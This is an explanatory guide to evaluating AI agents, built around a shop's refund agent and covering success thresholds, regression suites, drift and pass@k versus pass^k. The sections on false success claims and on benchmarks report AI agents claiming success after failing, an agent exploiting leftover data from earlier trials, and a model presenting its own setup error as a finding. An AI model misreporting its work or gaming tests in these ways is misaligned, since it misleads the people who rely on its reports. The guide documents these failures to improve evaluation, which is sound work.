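# Building evaluation into an AI agent: success measures, regression tests and safe improvement

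## What is being tested when an agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools over several steps. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can only answer, an agent can look up a record, change it, read the result and decide what to do next. Companies now use agents to write software, search for information and deal with customers. Their builders constantly revise them by swapping in a newer model, rewording an instruction or adding a tool. An evaluation, or "eval", is a test that gives an agent a task and applies a rule to decide whether it succeeded. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, teams without evals usually learn of a fault from complaints and then fix it without knowing what else the fix has broken.

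### One test from start to finish

Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order and the returns policy, and pays the refund, refuses it or hands the conversation to a person. The model can't do any of this alone, because it only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, does the rest. It includes the model's instructions, tool definitions, memory handling and the loop that runs the model.

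The harness sends the model its instructions, the list of tools and the customer's message. The model replies with either a message for the customer or a request to use a tool, such as a lookup of order 4127. The harness carries out the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on steps. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in coding agents, where the harness resends the full history at every call.

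To test the agent, its builders write a task, which is a test case with a defined starting state and success condition. Here the starting state is a copy of the shop's database in which a customer paid $40 for a kettle, order 4127, and received it nine days ago. She writes that the lid arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The shop's policy grants full refunds on damaged goods for 30 days. The agent succeeds if the database ends up with exactly one refund of $40 against order 4127 and no change to any other order. A second language model often plays the customer so that it can answer the agent's questions as she would.

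A trial is one attempt at the task. Its transcript is the full record: messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. Its outcome is the state of the world afterwards, here the contents of the refunds table. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the trial succeeded. For the kettle, a few lines of code that query the table are enough. The builders will want many more tasks, such as a return that comes too late, a customer who asks about somebody else's order, or a refund request for a $900 laptop that the agent must pass to a person. A suite is a set of tasks that they run and score together.

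Anthropic points out that an agent's score measures the model and the harness together. If the shop gives the same model different instructions, it has a different agent, which may well get a different score.

### When the closing message and the outcome differ

Suppose the kettle trial ends with a message telling the customer that $40 is on its way to her card, but the refunds table is empty. The payment tool may have returned "pending approval" and the model replied as though the money had been sent, or the model may never have called the tool. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark that classifies agents' errors step by step, has a category for such false reports. Its example is an agent that describes a draft order as submitted. Its rules treat the action and the later report as separate steps, because an agent can attempt an action properly, fail, and make its only error in reporting the result.

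Agents often claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 transcripts from eight model families on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which a program compares the final state with the correct one. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures ended with a claim of success. One agent announced a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Because most trials succeeded, these false claims occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail trials.

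Advani found the false claims by searching the closing messages of failed trials for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed". A manual check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them. But the search would also flag a trial in which the agent paid the refund and missed another change the task required, so part of that tenth may be incomplete work rather than false claims.

In the telecom tasks the share was only 3% of failures, possibly because the simulated customer can check the state of things independently. Advani leaves this explanation as a hypothesis and had only one set of tasks of this kind, with 15 cases. The kettle customer cannot check independently until her card statement arrives.

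Newer models still claim success after failing. On *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to make robots handle objects, an agent using the model Astra claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and two agents using Opus did so in 34.2% and 26.8% of theirs. Some attempts ran out of budget before the agent gave a verdict, so these rates don't include what it would have claimed. Agents also make the opposite error, completing a job but reporting failure. In a shop, that could be the more expensive mistake, because the customer writes again and the agent may pay her twice.

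### What ordinary software tests take for granted

To test a function that calculates a restocking fee, a programmer calls it with a known price and compares the result with the correct fee. If the function passes today, it will pass tomorrow unless somebody changes the code or something it depends on. When an agent passes a test, there is much less reason to be confident that it will pass again.

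An agent's runs vary because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random. Two trials of the kettle task can diverge from the first sentence. Builders could once reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as removed from the October 2026 version of its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call its models. One passing trial is therefore weak evidence that the next will pass.

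Early errors also carry forward, because the model rereads the whole conversation at each step, including its own mistakes. If it looks up order 4172 instead of 4127, it may then check the policy and calculate the amount correctly and write a courteous message, all for the wrong order. Each of those later steps would pass a test on its own.

The agent's route can also vary. It may read the policy before or after the order, and it may or may not ask for a photograph of the lid. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Its example is a flight-booking task in tau2-bench, where the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. An airline might judge the solution differently,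 and a shop would want to decide for itself whether its refund agent may use loopholes.

Finally, the agent changes the environment it is tested in. If one trial refunds the kettle, a second trial on the same database starts with the order already refunded, and the correct response is now to refuse. The builders therefore have to restore the starting state before every trial. Leftover data can also help an agent. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials.

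Ordinary tests are still useful. The payment tool is an ordinary program, so a test can establish that it records $40 as $40. But such tests reveal little about how the whole agent behaves. Ben Sghaier and colleagues inspected the automated checks of Qwen Code, a coding agent, and found that every concrete case of declining quality they had documented had passed all the checks.

### What can change under a deployed agent

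If the refund agent passes its suite and the shop releases it, the result may not hold indefinitely. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal agent as a model, tools, memory, learned skills and policies, any of which can change independently, and adds that users' tasks also change over time. The equivalent list for the shop's agent follows.

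| What can change | An example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider retires the version in use | The builders choose the version; the provider sets the last date |
| Instructions | A new line asks for shorter replies | The builders |
| Tools | The payment processor renames a field | The builders for their own tools, outside firms for the others |
| Harness | An update drops older messages to save money | The builders, or a supplier if they use its harness |
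| Serving infrastructure | The provider sends requests to different servers | The provider |
| Reference documents | The return window shrinks from 30 days to 14 | Usually another department of the shop |
| Users | After the holidays, people write about gifts and have no order number | Nobody |

Builders can make an agent much worse by changing the parts they control. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how a lower default setting, a harness bug and one added line of instructions each made the company's coding agent worse in spring 2026, while its API was unaffected. To measure the effect of the harness, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on the same 50 programming tasks with the same model. They found no statistically significant gain in tasks solved, though a test of 50 tasks could miss a modest gain. Later releases cost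 more to run because they used nearly twice as many tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. Users who notice a decline after an update tend to blame the model.

A team that adopts someone else's harness also has to deal with how often it changes. The five projects that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

The builders can keep a model version only as long as the provider offers it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on November 30. OpenAI's *Deprecations* contains similar notices, with six months' warning for a group of audio and transcription models in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes names that always point to the latest stable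 Gemini model, so an agent that calls one of them can get a new model without any edit by its builders.

Serving infrastructure, the machines and software on which the provider runs the model, is even harder to observe. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers while the model names stayed the same. One bug sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* acknowledges that the company's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A shop testing its agent on a few dozen refund tasks would have had little chance of detecting it.

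People can easily suspect such a change where there was none. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report in *Test Before You Deploy* that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they take as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation between runs would explain the result just as well. They acknowledge that an outsider can rarely tell whether a difference comes from new weights, new safety policies, a new serving system or chance.

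Outside tools change in smaller ways that can cost money directly. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) lists the harmless-looking edits that developers make after deployment: renaming parameters, revising descriptions and adding tools. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) reports that a service used by a deployed agent silently switched from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75. If the refund agent fetched a 15% restocking fee from such a service, it might start to deduct 0.15%, and customers would not complain about being undercharged.

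The written procedures that agents follow also go stale as the services and settings they mention change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this decay. Qian and colleagues argue that the same change can disrupt a regular user but not a new one, because the notes in the agent's memory about the regular user still describe the old arrangement.

### Before release and in live use

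A suite run before release tests the agent as it stood that day, against customers the builders imagined. It puts no real money at risk, and the builders can repeat it for every change. Measurement in live use covers what real customers ask and detects changes that nobody at the shop made. In the percentage case, an agent monitoring the live system's logs detected that the values had shifted.

With live measurement, problems reach customers before the builders know about them, and no one has written down the right answer in advance. In the kettle task, the builders know that the lid is cracked because they wrote the task that way, but with a real customer they have only her word and perhaps a photograph.

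Writers often call the two kinds of evaluation offline and online, but they define the terms differently. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses "offline" for evaluation during development and "online" for evaluation of the running system. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) uses "offline" only for fixed datasets prepared in advance and counts reactive simulations as online. A development test with a simulated customer would therefore be offline under the first definition and online under the second.

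### Where evaluation-driven development comes from

Building an agent around its evaluations descends from test-driven development, a way of writing ordinary software. In *Canon TDD*, the programmer Kent Beck recalls writing a testing tool called SUnit in 1994 and demonstrating the method in October 1995. An Agile Alliance timeline dates his book on it to 2003. A programmer using the method lists the situations that the new behavior must handle, turns one of them into an automated test, and changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass, then moves on to the next item. Part of the aim, in Beck's words, is that "everything that used to work still works."

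Xia and colleagues applied the idea to language-model agents in November 2024, after reviewing 134 academic sources and 27 tools. They argue that test-driven development assumes fixed requirements, relies on pass-or-fail results and stops at release, whereas agents handle open-ended requests and keep changing after release. They therefore want evaluation to cover the whole system, including the harness, and to continue for as long as the agent runs. Their objection to pass-or-fail results seems too strong for the refund agent, since the $40 is either in the table or not, but it is more convincing for the tone of a refusal.

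In July 2025 *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* still described evaluation-driven development as an emerging idea. Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends it to working teams. In this approach, a team writes evaluations for a planned ability before the agent has it, then revises the agent until it performs well. The guide is based on the company's experience with its own products and its customers', and reports no controlled comparison with teams that work differently. Anthropic also departs from Beck's routine, in which a programmer makes each new test pass before starting the next. It often builds features in the hope that models will be able to handle them in a few months, and keeps tasks that mostly fail so that it can see which of those features work with a new model.

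## Stating before launch what counts as success

A team that writes its evaluations before building the agent has to decide early what it wants the agent to do. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of how the agent should handle unusual cases. Writing the tests makes them settle the difference. At the shop, one engineer may assume that the customer with the cracked lid should get a refund immediately, while another assumes she must send a photograph first. If they don't discover this disagreement before launch, customers with the same complaint may get different treatment.

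### From a purpose to a decision

A usable statement of success starts with the agent's purpose. The shop, for example, might want to settle refund requests correctly for less than it pays its staff to do so. The team then names an observable outcome that a person could check afterwards: the right amount refunded on the right order, no refund where the policy allows none, or the case waiting in a staff member's queue. A measure turns many outcomes into one number, such as the average cost per case, and a threshold sets how good that number has to be. Guardrail measures must not get worse, however much the main measure improves. Before anyone knows the result, the team also writes down which decision each possible result will trigger.

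Teams can easily skip that last step. If the shop has agreed only to "look at" the error rate, people will argue over what to do about a bad figure, and the months of work already done will weigh heavily in favor of launching. A team that has written "above 5%, we don't launch" can still change its mind, but everyone will see that it has.

Red Hat, a software company, described in March 2026 how it defined success for an agent that helps employees replace old laptops. Its team wrote 15 measures, each for one business requirement. One covers whether the agent checked that the employee was eligible, and another whether it asked for confirmation before opening a ticket. A language model reads each conversation and scores it from 0 to 1 on every measure. The team required a score of 1.0 for what the agent tells employees about the three-year replacement policy, and it suggests a threshold of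 0.7 for qualities that leave more room for judgment. Red Hat advises starting with the most critical requirements and adding others over time.

### What a wrong refund does to the sums

The shop can derive its threshold from money. Suppose a staff member costs $5 per case and an attempt by the agent costs $0.50. When the agent hands a case over, the shop pays for the attempt and then $5 more for the person. A wrong refund costs $60 on average, counting the money lost and the work of putting things right. Let *e* be the share of all cases that the agent hands over and *w* the share that end in a wrong refund. Then:

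cost per case = 0.50 + 5*e* + 60*w*

The agent saves money only while this total stays below $5. If it hands over 30% of cases, attempts and handovers together cost $2.00 per case. That leaves $3.00 for errors, so *w* must stay below 3/60, or 5%. With no handovers the limit would be 7.5%, and at 90% handovers the agent would save nothing even if it made no errors.

Compare a cautious agent and an eager one, assuming for the moment that every case they neither hand over nor refund wrongly ends correctly:

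| Who handles the cases | Handed over | Wrong refunds | Resolved | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | – | – | – | $5.00 |
| Cautious agent | 30% | 2% | 68% | $3.20 |
| Eager agent | 10% | 8% | 82% | $5.80 |

A team that chose by resolution rate would launch the eager agent. At 10,000 cases a month, it would cost the shop $8,000 more than its staff do, while the cautious agent would save $18,000.

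By the same figures, one wrong refund costs as much as twelve handovers, so the agent should hand a case to staff whenever the probability that a refund would be wrong is above one in twelve, about 8%. A model may estimate this probability badly, so the builders shouldn't rely on instructing it to apply the threshold. They can sort past cases into types, such as gifts without an order number, and send all new cases of a type to staff if the agent gets more than one in twelve of the past ones wrong.

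The formula assumes that staff never make mistakes. If they pay wrong refunds in 2% of their cases, each case they handle costs $6.20, including those the agent hands over. The eager agent then costs $5.92 per case, which is less than the staff but still much more than the cautious agent's $3.56. The eager agent becomes cheaper than the staff once their error rate passes about 1.5%, so the shop needs to know that rate before it sets a threshold for an agent.

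Breaking even is also a poor reason to launch. The shop might limit the cost to $4.00 per case, which allows wrong refunds in up to 3.3% of cases if the agent hands over 30% of them.

### Numbers that only resemble success

A proxy is a quantity that is easier to count than success and usually rises with it. The most common proxy is activity, such as the number of conversations the shop's agent handles. A customer who writes three times because the first two answers were useless adds three to that number. Satisfaction ratings are closer to what the shop cares about, but a customer who receives $40 she wasn't owed will probably give five stars, and one whom the agent correctly refuses may give one. The eager agent could well beat the cautious one on all three of activity, satisfaction and resolution rate.

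Proxies are still useful. For example, a falling satisfaction score might be the first sign of rudeness, which the refunds table doesn't record. The team can tell a proxy from a criterion by asking whether an agent could improve the number while leaving the shop or its customers worse off.

Cost per case also fails this check, because the formula has no term for customers whom the agent wrongly turns away. An agent that refused every request would hand over no cases and pay no wrong refunds, so its cost under the formula would be $0.50 per case, far less than that of either agent in the table.

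### What must not get worse

The shop can fix this by adding a guardrail measure, the share of valid claims that the agent refuses, with a limit of, say, 2%. It could instead put a price on each wrongful refusal and include that cost in the formula. Pricing makes sense where the shop can estimate the cost and would accept some of the harm in exchange for savings elsewhere. Separate limits suit harms that the shop would not accept for any likely saving, such as telling a stranger where a customer lives.

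A team can start from a list of risks to find such harms before they happen. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts the risks into six categories and matches each with kinds of test. The categories are factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, breaches of privacy and security, bias, instability when something changes, and deliberate misuse. Zhou wrote the framework for clinical research software, but most of the list also applies to a refund agent, which might state the return window wrongly, tell a customer how to repair a faulty heater, or pay a fraudster who claims to be the shop's manager. It might also ask some groups of customers for more proof than others, which an average over all customers would hide.

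Descript, whose agent helps people edit videos, built its evaluations around three dimensions that Anthropic quotes as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well." For the kettle refund, these mean leaving other orders alone, refunding $40, and explaining the refund clearly and courteously. Each dimension gets its own score, so a courteous explanation can't make up for a wrong payment. Descript's product team defined the criteria. People first graded the results by hand, and language models later took over, with periodic checks against human judgment.

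Anthropic outlines a similar combination for an agent handling a frustrated customer's refund request. A program checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, and a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. The agent must also verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and finish within ten turns. Anthropic generally advises against prescribing an agent's steps, but the identity check deserves an exception. A test that looks only at the refunds table would pass an agent that skipped the check and happened to pay the right person.

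A guardrail measure may reveal little about whether the agent did its job. Red Hat's measure for the replacement policy passes any conversation in which the agent never mentions how old a laptop must be, because the team wanted only to catch false statements. An agent that said nothing useful would get a perfect score, so the team needs its other measures to check whether employees get their laptops.

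With the limits in place, the shop can complete its statement by listing what it will do:

| Result before launch | Decision |
|---|---|
| Cost at most $4.00, every guardrail measure within its limit | Release to a small share of customers |
| Cost between $4.00 and $5.00, every guardrail measure within its limit | Keep the agent in-house, where it drafts replies for staff to approve |
| Cost above $5.00 | Do not release; work on whichever term of the formula is largest |
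| Any guardrail measure over its limit | Do not release, whatever the cost |

The shop will need another such list for results that arrive after the agent goes live. It should also decide whether its thresholds apply to the average case or to repeated success on the same case. The metric pass^k measures repeated success as the chance that all k trials succeed.

### Writing the first tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, though many teams put off evaluation because they think they need hundreds. Early in development, a single change often has a large effect, so a small suite is enough to detect it, but a mature agent needs more and harder tasks. Teams can usually draw tasks from the checks developers already perform before each release and, for a live product, from the bug tracker and support queue. The refund agent has no customers yet,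 but its first tasks can come from refunds the shop's staff had to reverse and refusals they had to apologize for.

Anthropic also warns that evaluations get harder to build the longer a team waits, because the team then has to work out from a running system what success was supposed to mean. But Bolt started after its app-building agent was already in wide use, and still had a working evaluation system within three months.

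A good task is one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. Suppose a customer returns headphones she calls "barely used", and the policy accepts goods "in resalable condition". One clerk would refund her and another would not, so the agent's result depends on which clerk wrote the grader. If the team stated in the task that the seal is broken, and in the policy that the shop does not take back opened headphones, both clerks would refuse. In a case like this, the test has exposed a gap in the policy that the shop would have had to close anyway.

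The agent must also be able to learn, from the task and its tools, everything that the grader will check. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for coding agents, found that an agent could write a perfect script and still fail if the task didn't say where to save it and the grader looked in only one place. The shop would make the same mistake if its grader required an internal code for damaged goods that isn't in the agent's instructions.

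To catch such faults, the builders prepare a reference solution, a known correct result that passes every grader. For the kettle, one of them looks up the order by hand, pays the $40 through the same tool the agent will use, and runs the grader. If the result fails, they need to repair the task or the grader before testing any agent. Anthropic adds that when a leading model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is more often broken than too hard.

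A test suite also needs tasks in which the agent should hold back. When Anthropic added web search to its Claude.ai assistant, it wanted the model to look up the weather but to answer from its own knowledge when someone asked who founded Apple. If the suite had contained only questions that need a search, a model that searched for almost everything could have scored well. The team therefore tested both kinds of question, and revised the instructions and the tests many times to find a balance.

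Two tasks already on the shop's list are of this kind: the late return and the question about someone else's order. In a third, a customer could ask how refunds work, and the agent should explain without issuing one. An agent would fail all three if it refunded everyone, and it would fail the kettle task if it refused everyone.

However, tasks taken from failures can't be used to estimate *w* in the cost formula, because they are harder than ordinary requests by design. An agent that gets 15% of them wrong might get only 2% of a normal week's cases wrong. To estimate costs, the shop needs a second set of tasks drawn at random from past cases, and someone senior needs to check the staff's decisions in those cases. This set also has to be larger, because an agent that pays wrong refunds in 5% of cases has about a one in thirteen chance of making no such error in 50 cases.

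Builders can also fit an agent to the few cases they keep trying. Red Hat's team tested its laptop agent by hand in a few set conversations and concluded that a fairly small model would work with one long set of instructions. Automated evaluation later showed that the team had tuned the instructions to those conversations. The shop can guard against this by setting some tasks aside and not looking at them while it revises the agent.

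### Why a public benchmark is not enough

Public benchmarks save the time of writing tasks, but none contains this shop's policy or its $60 cost for a wrong refund, even those that cover retail customers and refunds, such as tau2-bench. A model's rank on general tests may also be a poor guide to its performance on a particular company's work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes one such test. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it sets for employees. None met that standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A company that looked only at the index would know which models lead, but not that they fall short of what this employer expects.

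Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round that Epoch ran in October, with 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to planning research. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, along with roughly the information a new employee would have. It made one attempt at each task without human help. With so few tasks and attempts, luck could noticeably change a model's average. The results also concern Epoch's kind of work, so they are a poor basis for choosing a model to handle a shop's refunds.

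In that October round the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the points on Epoch's grading lists. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. They add that the models may have earned the easier points. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about those models. Such a report might earn points on a checklist for its design, execution and write-up even though its main conclusion is wrong.

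These results were useful to Epoch because it tied a threshold to a decision. A score of 100% means that Epoch can let a model do the task alone. Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable simple chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to separate new models from older ones, without comparing either with a competent person. They favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, likewise argue that a higher score does not reliably mean better work, and blame designs still modeled on older language-processing tests. Benchmarks also vary in quality.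 Epoch reviews other groups' benchmarks as well, and Mantell and Stewart count one in its latest batch that Epoch could verify, three with flaws and four with too little information to judge.

A company's own tasks can mislead it in the same way if they don't resemble the work. Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by the model Opus 4.5 because it tested the model on writing code in a single step, and the model had improved mainly on longer jobs. According to Anthropic, Qodo then built a new set of tests in which the model works as an agent, and the improvement became much clearer. The shop can use public scores to pick three or four models to try, but should choose among them by how they perform on its own tasks.

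### Where the law requires it

The law requires some providers to set their criteria in advance. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen, like the shop's 3.3% limit on wrong refunds. The provider chooses the numbers. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary refund handling.

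The Act as adopted set these duties to apply from August 2, 2026, for the uses it lists, and from August 2, 2027, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. A company with a high-risk system should therefore take its deadline from the amended Act, not from guides written in 2024 or 2025.

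American law applies the same idea to changes in medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan when they submit a device for review. In its guidance for devices that use AI, finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing them and testing them against acceptance criteria set beforehand, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, provided it follows the protocol and each update meets the criteria.

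Defining the criteria early is worthwhile for the manufacturer because it only has to do so once and can then update its product faster. The refund agent's builders have no regulator to satisfy, but they could make a similar agreement with the shop's finance department about which changes they may release on their own and what each change must achieve before release.

Neither law specifies how to build the tests. Zhou writes that such documents state what a company must demonstrate, but not how it should test a language model inside its product.

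### When people find their criteria by reading outputs

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found reason to doubt an assumption behind rules like Article 9, that people can say what they want before they see what a system produces. They built a tool called EvalGen, in which a language model proposes criteria for judging another model's outputs and writes several candidate graders for each criterion. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the graders that agree best with those marks. Nine practitioners who used language models in real products tried EvalGen while the researchers watched.

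The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Some went back and changed marks they had already given. The tool let people grade a few outputs before choosing any criteria, and even those who began this way kept refining their criteria afterward. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging some outputs, because some criteria depend on what the model produces.

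The study had only nine participants, and the researchers supplied the task, so the participants may have known less about what they wanted than they would for their own products. They also judged text produced from a single instruction, not an agent that changes a database. Still, Red Hat reports much the same from its own product, where the team kept revising its measures as it found unusual cases.

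Some of the shop's criteria are more likely to drift than others. Reading transcripts won't change anyone's mind about whether order 4127 should show one refund of $40, but views about what makes a good refusal are much more likely to shift. Suppose the team begins by requiring that refusals be polite and cite the policy. Its members then read 30 transcripts and notice that when the agent refuses a late claim for a broken appliance, it never mentions that the manufacturer's warranty may still cover the appliance. Nobody had thought to require that, but it now seems obvious that a good refusal should include it.

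The team can revise the criteria as long as it gives each version a number, records what changed, when, who agreed and which transcripts prompted the change, and regrades its stored transcripts. Suppose 92% of the current agent's transcripts on the refusal tasks passed under version 1, and 61% of the same transcripts pass under version 2. If a revised agent then scores 70% under version 2, it has improved by nine percentage points. A team that compared the 70% with the old 92% would conclude that the agent had become much worse and might discard a good change.

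Version numbers don't prevent someone from adjusting the criteria to favor an agent they want to launch. The team can make this harder by having its experts read transcripts without knowing which version of the agent produced them. It should also read transcripts and revise the criteria early, then freeze the criteria before the run that decides the launch. This order fits the wording of Article 9, which requires metrics to be defined before the test but doesn't forbid reading outputs before defining them.

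A new model will sometimes do things that appear in no earlier transcript. If it offers store credit instead of a refund and the customer accepts, for example, the team will have to decide whether that is a success, a wrong refund or an outcome the formula doesn't yet cover. The team should add its decision to the next version of the criteria and regrade the old transcripts under that version, but it should judge the current launch by the version it froze beforehand.

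## One success, or success every time

Before the shop can compare results with its thresholds, it has to decide how to count a task that the agent passes on some trials and fails on others. Suppose the builders run the kettle task five times and the agent refunds the $40 correctly in four of them. They could record a score of 80%, count the task as a success because the agent passed at least once, or count it as a failure because the agent didn't pass every time. The right choice depends on the product.

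### Three ways to count

The measure pass@1 is the chance that a single trial succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k trials succeed. With k = 1 the three are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Researchers were already using pass@k to evaluate models that write code when Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k with tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Even the best agents they tested solved fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

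To estimate these chances, a team runs each task m times, where m is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the formulas for both measures. For one task they are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. For the kettle, m is 5 and c is 4. There are ten ways to choose three of the five trials, and four of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. Every choice of three includes a success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Five trials give only a rough estimate for one task, but the team averages the estimates over the whole suite.

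Cubing the 80% to get 51% is simpler, but it makes agents look too consistent. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, its true pass^2 is 25%. In two trials, it will succeed twice with probability 1/4, once with probability 1/2 and never with probability 1/4. Squaring the observed success rate gives 100%, 25% and 0% respectively, which averages 37.5%. The formula gives 100%, 0% and 0%, which averages the correct 25%.

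### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two versions of the refund agent both pass 75% of their trials:

| Version | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 42% | 98% |
| Always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks, never on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The builders of the second version should look at the tasks it never passes. Perhaps the policy document doesn't mention gifts, or the agent has no tool for finding an order without a number. Trying these tasks again won't help, but the builders can supply what is missing and send such cases to staff until then.

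The first version can do every task, so its builders should compare passing and failing transcripts of the same task to find where they diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a coding agent whose reasoning in two runs was identical for the first 93 tokens. It then searched a single file in one run and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and found the right place. If the refund agent fails whenever it skips the policy lookup, the builders can make the harness do the lookup every time.

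Real agents usually solve some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. One agent, using the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the faults on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). If it had been equally likely to solve every fault, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%, so some faults were much easier for it than others. Still, in a typical set of five attempts, it solved 37% of the faults at least once but not every time. A stronger agent, using Devstral-2, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Both models are well behind the current leaders, so the gaps between these measures may be different for newer agents.

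### Which measure a product needs

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether a failed attempt can be discarded before it does harm. A coding agent can write five versions of a repair in separate copies of a program. If the developer can reliably identify a correct version by running the program's tests, only one version has to succeed, and pass@k is the right measure. The refund agent can't work this way, because a wrong payment reaches someone's card before a second attempt starts. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the right result every time.

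However, each customer normally gets one attempt, so the number of wrong refunds in a month depends only on the average over ordinary cases, which the shop's cost formula uses. The two versions in the table would cost the shop the same if their failures were equally expensive.

Consistency also matters when an agent handles identical requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two, under the same policy. A company that treats identical claims differently risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. Consistency matters too when a person or process relies on several results in a row. If an agent prepares the shop's accounts every working day and has an independent 98% chance of success each day, it will complete a five-day week without an error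 only about 90% of the time. A team should set k to the number of consecutive successes its product needs.

### What each success costs

Repeated attempts also cost money. The cost per success is the total spent on all trials, including failures, divided by the number of successes. The DeepSWE-preview agent needed about 2.9 attempts per solved fault when it tried each fault once. If it always made five attempts at each fault, it would need about 9.5 per solved fault, or fewer if it stopped at the first success.

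An agent that costs less per attempt can cost more per success. At $0.30 per attempt and a 50% success rate, each success costs $0.60. At $0.50 per attempt and a 90% success rate, each success costs about $0.56, and the same number of attempts leaves one fifth as many failures to clean up. Cost per success doesn't include that cleanup. It is a good guide when failures are harmless, such as drafts that staff throw away, but the shop still needs its full formula for an agent that pays customers directly.

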